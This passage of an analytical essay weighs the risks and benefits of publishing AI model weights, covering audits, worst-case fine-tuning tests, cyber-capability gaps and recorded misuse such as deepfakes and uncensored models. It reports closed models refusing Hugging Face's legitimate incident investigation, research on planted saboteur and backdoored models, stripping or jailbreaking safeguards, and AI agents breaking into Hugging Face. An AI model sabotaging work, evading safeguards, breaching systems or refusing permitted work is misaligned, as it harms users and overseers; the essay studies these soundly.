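A developer can give selected auditors the same access without publishing the code or weights. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, Anthropic's own staff audited it for hidden goals and similar faults, with help from AI agents. An outside auditor could work under the same conditions. Private auditors can also see material that a company wouldn't publish, such as confidential training data or records of how its employees use the model.

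Anthropic has tested its private audits on planted faults too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tool ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. One researcher then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly. The tool's summaries and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations were lost among the rest.

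This test was easy because the saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did, but it illustrates an advantage of insiders. The models were trained on real records of work at Anthropic and misbehaved mostly on similar tasks, so an outsider who downloaded one might have used it for months without noticing anything wrong.

The experiment did not test auditor independence, because the auditor worked for the company whose model he was judging. A company also wants its auditors to find a fault it has planted, so Volkswagen's engineers could have passed such a test while concealing the emissions software. Private access can give auditors the technical means to do a good audit, but someone other than the developer has to choose the auditors and let them publish what they find.

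Public weights also help indirectly by giving researchers models to practice on. AuditBench, the UK contest and the replication of the hidden-objective model all used Llama, Lamerton and Roger used Qwen, and Bulut used Gemma. Methods developed on these models can then help private auditors examine closed ones. This benefit doesn't depend on publishing the most capable models, since older and smaller ones have been good enough for most of this work.

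### Recruited auditors and volunteers

Researchers recruited or programmed the reviewers in these experiments, told them to look for faults, and gave them time and equipment. The experiments therefore measure whether a reviewer who looks can find a fault, but not whether anyone would look without being asked. OpenClaw's code was public for about two months before its first security advisory.

Most of the reviewers also knew roughly what to look for, whereas a volunteer who downloads a new model starts without such hints. The AuditBench agent knew that every model had a planted behavior. GPT-6 Astra's instructions for the stroke models listed the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted, but didn't mention that any had been planted. A script written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws, so part of the AI's success may have come from the instructions. Lamerton and Roger's auditors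 made no progress until they knew the politician's name. Code scanners caught far more of OpenClaw's flaws once Zhang and colleagues gave them rules based on earlier flaws.

Volunteers also have to recognize when a model has nothing wrong with it. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on stroke models with no planted flaw. Across all the models, it made 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, and 60 percent of those failed a test the two had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to matter, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. A wrong guess only loses points in a contest, but in public review somebody has to investigate it, and maintainers of open-source code already receive more reports than they can handle.

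AI reviewers could partly make up for a shortage of volunteers. Each of Bulut's reviews took about 12 seconds once the script had prepared the page, so a site that hosts models could in principle check every upload for which it also had the original model. But even with a low rate of false alarms, most warnings could be false. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 fine-tuned models and 100 of them (an invented figure) have a backdoor. At the rates Bulut measured from the weights, the reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100, along with roughly 2,200 clean models. Only about one warning in 27 would be genuine, and people would still have to work out which.

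## Tests of what published weights add for misusers

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can measure how much they would help people who want to do harm, and can still decide to keep them private. Such a test estimates marginal risk by comparing what a misuser could do with the new model to what the same person could already do with other tools.

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train its safeguards away. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for one 2026 model. A tester therefore has to alter the model as a hostile user would, making it as dangerous as possible, before comparing it with the alternatives. The result is still only a minimum estimate of what the weights add for misusers, because attackers may be more skilled than the tester, or somebody may later find a better way to train the same weights. The test also measures ability,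 which leads to harm only if somebody has a reason to use it, has the necessary materials, and has a victim who can't stop them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind in the summer of 2025, and Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI had delayed its gpt-oss models that July for more safety testing (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*).

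OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training methods and computing power, so this was a demanding test for 2025.

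Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It scored slightly higher than the open models on some biology tests, but on most tests at least one of them came close. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download, and released it in August 2025.

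The comparison with other open models was cautious, since it probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for harm but had not done the same with the other models, which might have scored higher if it had.

Özcan and colleagues object that the test relied on a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, which raised the baseline for the next release. OpenAI's study partly avoids this problem because its "High" level doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model. But OpenAI defines that level and can redefine it. Three outside groups reviewed its methods, but none could stop the release.

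A fixed limit can also lead a developer to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already public, which gives up the benefits of publication and prevents little harm. Comparing a model with the latest open model shows what its release would add for misusers, while comparing it with a fixed limit shows how dangerous the available models have become. A developer could report both comparisons, but RAND's review of 37 model families found that few developers test altered versions of their models at all.

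### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer that finds too much dangerous knowledge in a model could train the next one without it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full collection of text and others on a version with material on dangerous biology filtered out.

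Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and no measurable loss of ability in others. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model had mostly failed within a few dozen steps, and the best lasted less than a tenth as long as filtering.

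The likely reason is that suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If a model was never trained on the material, the attacker has to teach it, which takes more data, time and skill.

But a filtered model could still answer questions about a dangerous document that somebody gave it, so an attacker with a search tool and the right papers can get around much of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with test questions, which are a poor measure of whether the model could help somebody in a laboratory. Their models were also small, and filtering had failed with gpt-oss.

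Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove much of the literature on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model that can explain how programs work and why they fail can already provide much of what an attacker needs.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still rank careful selection of training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The alternatives, however, are weak. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent preprint that found no current method able to withstand every kind of tampering.

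### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of what a model knows can't show whether a person could act on its advice. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In a real laboratory, the participants attempted a set of biology tasks that together imitated the work needed to make a virus.

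AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About 5 percent of the AI group did, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group. This result is reassuring and is better evidence than a quiz, because reading correct instructions is much easier than carrying them out.

But only nine people finished, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, just short of a statistically significant difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than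 against a moderate one.

The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Its participants used AI models from mid-2025, and by the summer of 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. On that estimate, people could by then download models roughly as good as those in the trial, or better. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse. The trial gives good reason not to assume that such scores carry over to laboratory work, but it doesn't show that they never will.

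The trial tested novices, but a trained biologist who lacks one skill may be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" and gain more than a beginner who struggles with every step. The trial also compared AI with no AI, so it didn't measure what open weights add for someone who can already use a closed model.

### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

Hacking is easier to test because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer and the tester can count its successes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

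In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, including analyzing unfamiliar programs and attacking websites. AISI then gave it ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models.

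Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results overstate how well the models would do against a company with a good security team. They may also understate what the open models can do, since AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. The open models were also cheaper, with one long run costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either of two Claude models. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, although it was weaker on the network.

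In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, judging the model about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the strongest closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building an exploit (a working attack on a vulnerability), it scored 21.4, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, assessed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

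| Estimate | Model or models | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, various abilities | Open-weight models generally | 3 to 12 months |

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but if repairs take as long as Lbath and colleagues found, a four-month lead could be nearly over by the time the typical patch is ready.

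Comparing the models' abilities also leaves out the difference in safeguards. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. With those safeguards on, a closed model may refuse a harmful request, and its developer can close the account of somebody who keeps trying. An open model that is several months behind can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a more capable closed one.

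GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the tester asked. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the tester used publicly known tricks to get around the refusal. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

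GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that they would help anyone.

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed or one retrained for harm. Removing the safeguards might have made little difference for exploit development, because the model wasn't refusing those requests anyway. Retraining could make more of a difference, as Z.ai itself showed that August.

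### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. In Z.ai's own testing, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

So within two months of GLM-5.2's release, additional training had more than doubled its base model's performance on this test. Seger and colleagues had raised this risk from fine-tuning. Z.ai had far more expertise and computing power than an ordinary criminal, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the same starting point.

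The model card says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Only the speed can have been a surprise, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. People who run the weights themselves can avoid these protections, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what they did with the model.

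*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted partners. Z.ai's model card gives no results from that evaluation, nor does it report a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer retrains the model for harm and tests it again. Outsiders therefore can't tell what findings would have led Z.ai not to publish.

A delay can still help if defenders use the time to repair software. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them severe, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But overloaded maintainers had only two weeks to act on the reports.

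A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory, as far as they knew, to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia isn't entirely detached, since some of its staff worked with people from Z.ai on Tse and colleagues' risk framework. Still, the delay set a precedent that others can now ask Z.ai's competitors to follow.

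Z.ai published the weights on August 28. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the license requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. That rule might make a large cloud company more careful, but it doesn't affect a criminal who runs a private copy. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The title of KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the minimum as 217 gigabytes, far more than most home computers can handle, although a criminal group could rent the machines.

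### Anthropic's report

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on September 29, Anthropic reported that anyone could now download a model, GLM-5.3, with hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious people but can also help defenders.

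Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench's tasks and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a different set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent, Mythos Preview in 6 percent, and GLM-5.2 in none. An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

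The browser experiment is closer to a real attack than ExploitBench because the model had to find the flaws itself. ExploitBench gives the model a known vulnerability and the patch that fixes it, so a high score mainly shows a danger to people who haven't installed the patch. But the browser experiment was a single session led by a skilled researcher, so it doesn't show how often a less capable person would succeed.

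Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to check its claims against other sources. Other assessments support its claims about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

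Anthropic's complaint about the safeguards is less decisive. Its testers got around them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques, and the same techniques failed against Claude. Stronger refusals might have slowed casual misusers, as a filter in a deepfake program might, but a determined group could have removed them.

How much GLM-5.3 adds also depends on which other models a misuser could use. In Z.ai's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scores 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 22 points higher than Kimi K3, another Chinese open model from that summer, but 24 points lower than Anthropic's closed Fable 5. CAISI measured almost the same score for Kimi K3 as Z.ai did. Somebody who could misuse Fable 5 undetected would gain nothing from GLM-5.3. For somebody whose account Anthropic would close, Kimi K3 is the better comparison, and GLM-5.3's 22-point lead over it is large.

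### Replies from supporters of open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied on October 6 that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert was right to separate what a model can do in a test from harm that somebody has suffered. Anthropic, CAISI and the others measured only ability. If GLM-5.3 had immediately let large numbers of amateurs carry out devastating attacks, some of those attacks would probably have come to light within weeks.

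Slower or smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed by then. Criminals need time to adopt a tool, and companies may take months to discover a break-in. Even then, investigators may not learn which model the attacker used, because Z.ai has no record of how private copies are used. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for misuse, so a lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

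Supporters also argue that published weights help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because closed American models had refused to help with questions about the attack. The lack of a strict safeguard was useful in this case, though it involved only one, technically skilled company. Z.ai argues more broadly that an open world needs "an open shield" because attackers can already study its software.

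Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than most of their victims, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims. Hugging Face had engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during an attack, but a hospital that installs patches months late gets little protection from a model it could download.

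## Recorded misuse of published models

OpenAI spent nine months in 2019 looking for misuse of GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights it had at first withheld. It published the model in four sizes, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November, with intermediate versions in May and August. In August, OpenAI said that malicious use of the third version could change its plan to publish the fourth.

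*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. The company watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements, and consulted security experts. It found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The discussions had declined by May 2019. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted their interest. When the largest version came out in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

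This kind of monitoring finds only people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Machine-written text is also hard to recognize. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. A spammer who used GPT-2 quietly would probably have escaped notice.

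Still, if GPT-2 had been very useful to spammers, some of them would probably have shared code for it. The model may just not have been good enough. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of it took a lot of human oversight, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators improved. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI found nobody using it that way. GPT-2's record is therefore mildly reassuring about that model, but it is poor evidence about the risks of publishing more capable models.

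### Deepfake models and their downloads

Image models have a worse record. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected data on every model that creators had tagged "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since the site's launch in November 2022. Nearly all seemed designed to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Most were LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files, and some creators said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person to make one.

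The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of two popular open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones. They read each version's name and description and judged that about 2,080 were made to imitate a real person. Of those, 96 percent imitated women. Not all the targets were famous. One person whom a creator had tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

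It is unclear how many of these models people used to make sexual pictures. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2 percent "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and the tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, for ethical reasons.

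A download count doesn't measure the number of users, pictures or victims. One person may download a hundred models and never use them, while another makes thousands of pictures with one model or shares the file with friends. Suppose one download in 10,000 led to a single sexual picture. The 14.9 million downloads would then have produced about 1,500 pictures. If one in 100 led to ten pictures, the total would be about 1.5 million. Both assumptions are invented, and the download figures are equally consistent with either.

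Download and upload counts are more useful for comparisons. In the hand-labeled sample, 98 percent of the Civitai downloads of deepfake models were for models of women, so the harm clearly falls mostly on women, although its total size is unknown. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 percent of the Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake models. The timing is decent evidence that publishing a better image model increased the supply of deepfake models, although Civitai's general growth may explain part of the increase.

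### Language models without safeguards

Researchers have also counted language models that people altered to remove their safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported that a Hugging Face search for either of two common labels, one of them "uncensored", returned about 7,000 models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the newest and largest count and cites two others, one by B. A. Sokhansanj and one from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime.

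| Count | What it includes | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | Altered models | Casper searched for two labels |
| 8,608 | Altered models | Sokhansanj surveyed Hugging Face in 2025 |
| About 11,000 | Altered models | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used software that learned from a small set of known examples |
| 12,360 | 3,471 altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets | 10a Labs searched for keywords and had GPT-5 sort the results |

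The differences between these totals don't measure growth, because the researchers searched in different ways and counted different things. Two thirds of the 10a Labs total is copies that people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so that total could be quite inaccurate.

Upload dates are a better guide to growth. 10a Labs found about 89 newly altered models a month from January 2024 until November 2025, when altering models became much easier to automate. It found about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Many of these were small models, which are easier to run at home but less capable.

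People may want an altered model for fiction, for security work, or because they find refusals annoying, so the existence of one isn't evidence of harm in itself. Altered models also don't always comply with requests. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe ones.

To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that used or recommended these models. It found 1,643 and classed 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 1,232 could have had harmless or harmful uses. Together the programs had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each, so most attracted little public interest, though criminals have no reason to star the tools they use. The malicious programs are evidence of what their developers wanted to do, but not of whether anyone was defrauded or hacked.

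### AI-made child abuse imagery

The best-documented harm involves sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-made images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. The foundation is a British charity that has legal permission to view such material and works to get it removed from the internet.

Many of the victims are real children, as offenders make adapters from photographs of particular children, including some whose abuse was recorded years ago. The foundation has found free adapters made from images of one survivor, now in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia. On one dark web forum in December 2025, its analysts counted 202 models for making abuse imagery, some of which imitated known victims or child actors.

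The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined, which implies about 7,000 in 2024 and a rise of roughly 15 percent in 2025. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders may have switched from stills to video, as the foundation's analysts believe, or the analysts may have searched different places. The foundation says its totals depend partly on where it searches and what the public reports. It also can't see what offenders keep on their own machines or exchange through encrypted services.

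The foundation's analysts describe open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice" because people can run them offline with no moderation. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the analysts say offenders started using them immediately, which may help explain the increase in videos. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also say that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. Their support isn't fully independent, because Stephen Casper helped write the report, and when he and his colleagues make the same point elsewhere, they cite the foundation and Hawkins and colleagues.

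The foundation's best evidence on marginal risk comes from offenders' discussions on dark web forums. On some forums, they advise each other against using cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the company could trace them, and some forums ban people who try. These offenders evidently don't consider closed models an adequate substitute for published ones, so at least some of them would probably have made less of this material if nobody had published capable image models. Others are less cautious. In January 2026, the foundation's analysts found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok.

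Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* records 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of fakes, including ordinary photo edits, and a child usually can't know what software someone used. Children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025, so part of the increase may come from more of them using the option.

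### Whether visibility restrained misuse

Civitai publicly displayed deepfake models with their names, sample pictures and popularity. This allowed Hawkins and colleagues to count them, but it also made them easy to find for people who wanted one. Instead of objecting, some users left tips. These totaled only about $1,500 for more than 34,000 models, so money probably wasn't the main reason people made them.

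The sites enforced their rules unevenly. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's rule covered only the pictures on the site, so a model that could produce sexual images of a real woman could stay up as long as its sample pictures were decent. Both sites let people ask for a model's removal, but Hawkins and colleagues don't say how often anyone asked or how often the models were removed.

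Civitai did much better with models of children. Hawkins and colleagues found none designed to produce realistic pictures of minors. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse imagery, and was removing another five to ten models a month. The difference suggests that a host can keep a category of model off its site if it has a clear rule and looks for violations instead of waiting for complaints. But it can't stop people from sharing such models elsewhere, as they did with the 202 models on the dark web forum.

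Hawkins and colleagues' data end before May 2025, when outside pressure led Civitai to ban all models of real people. Regulators and journalists could see what was on the site, which probably helped indirectly to bring about the ban, but two and a half years of visibility to other users had not been enough to do so.

There is less evidence about removing altered language models. One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it. It reports that copies remain available elsewhere, but not how many of the 936 do. Altered models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often under other people's accounts, so deleting the original usually achieves little. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies, so a host could make these models harder to find by removing copies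 from very few accounts, at least until other people uploaded the files again.

Generating child abuse imagery is a crime in Britain, so most people can't lawfully test whether a newly published model will produce it. The British government has planned to let designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, run these tests. A developer could give these testers private access to a model before release.

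### Misuse of closed systems

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 organizations and broke into a few. It got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the organizations and published a report that November.

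A few weeks later, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers. In mid-January 2026, while regulators in several countries were investigating, xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

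Comparing Grok's three million images with Civitai's 14.9 million downloads doesn't show which kind of system does more harm, because the downloads were of tools for making images. Nobody knows how many images people made with the downloaded models, since they made them on their own computers. Grok's images were unusually easy to count because it posted many of them publicly on X.

The provider's logs are the only record of how people use most closed models, and nobody keeps such logs for a downloaded model. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These analyses can cover a company's own customers but not people who run an open model privately.

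Recorded cases can make a closed model appear to be misused more often than an open one when the only difference is how much misuse is detected. Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse a closed model and 1,000 misuse an open one. If, to use made-up rates, the closed model's provider catches 30 percent of its misusers and the police trace 2 percent of the open model's, there will be 300 recorded cases for the closed model and 20 for the open one, a 15-fold difference. The number of users also affects the count, because a popular product can have more misusers than an obscure one even if its safeguards are better.

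The records can also be biased in the opposite direction. Researchers can count altered models and their downloads on public sites, but outsiders learn whether a company's safeguards failed or succeeded only if the company reports it or something goes publicly wrong. The records therefore show more about the tools available for open models and more about how closed models are used. Companies also choose which cases to publish and may prefer those they caught early.

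Even a victim with good records may be unable to tell which kind of model was involved. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study after AI agents broke into it in July 2026, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company still didn't know whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI could name models involved because it had been running them. Fortune (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

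A closed model's provider can also act on the misuse it finds, as Anthropic did, but the Grok case shows that a provider may not act promptly.

These cases also suggest that misusers weigh capability and privacy differently. The spies used Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would notice, perhaps because it was more capable than the open models of the time. The offenders on the dark web forums accepted somewhat weaker image models in return for privacy. As open models improve, fewer people will have to give up one to get the other.

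### Hugging Face's use of an open model in defense

Freedom from a provider's control can also help defenders. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried using closed AI models to analyze the attack logs, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune, Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

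Hugging Face then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials had to leave its systems.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows a real benefit of publishing weights, but one unrelated to public review. The company needed a capable model that would do the work and that it could run without asking permission. An attacker would value the same things. Hugging Face made good use of the same freedom that others abused with deepfake models and malicious programs.

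After the case, Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Providers could offer some of the same help without publishing anything by giving vetted security teams a version of the model that refuses less. But the teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company unless the provider let them run the model privately. They would also need approval in advance, because a company can't wait for a credential check during a break-in.
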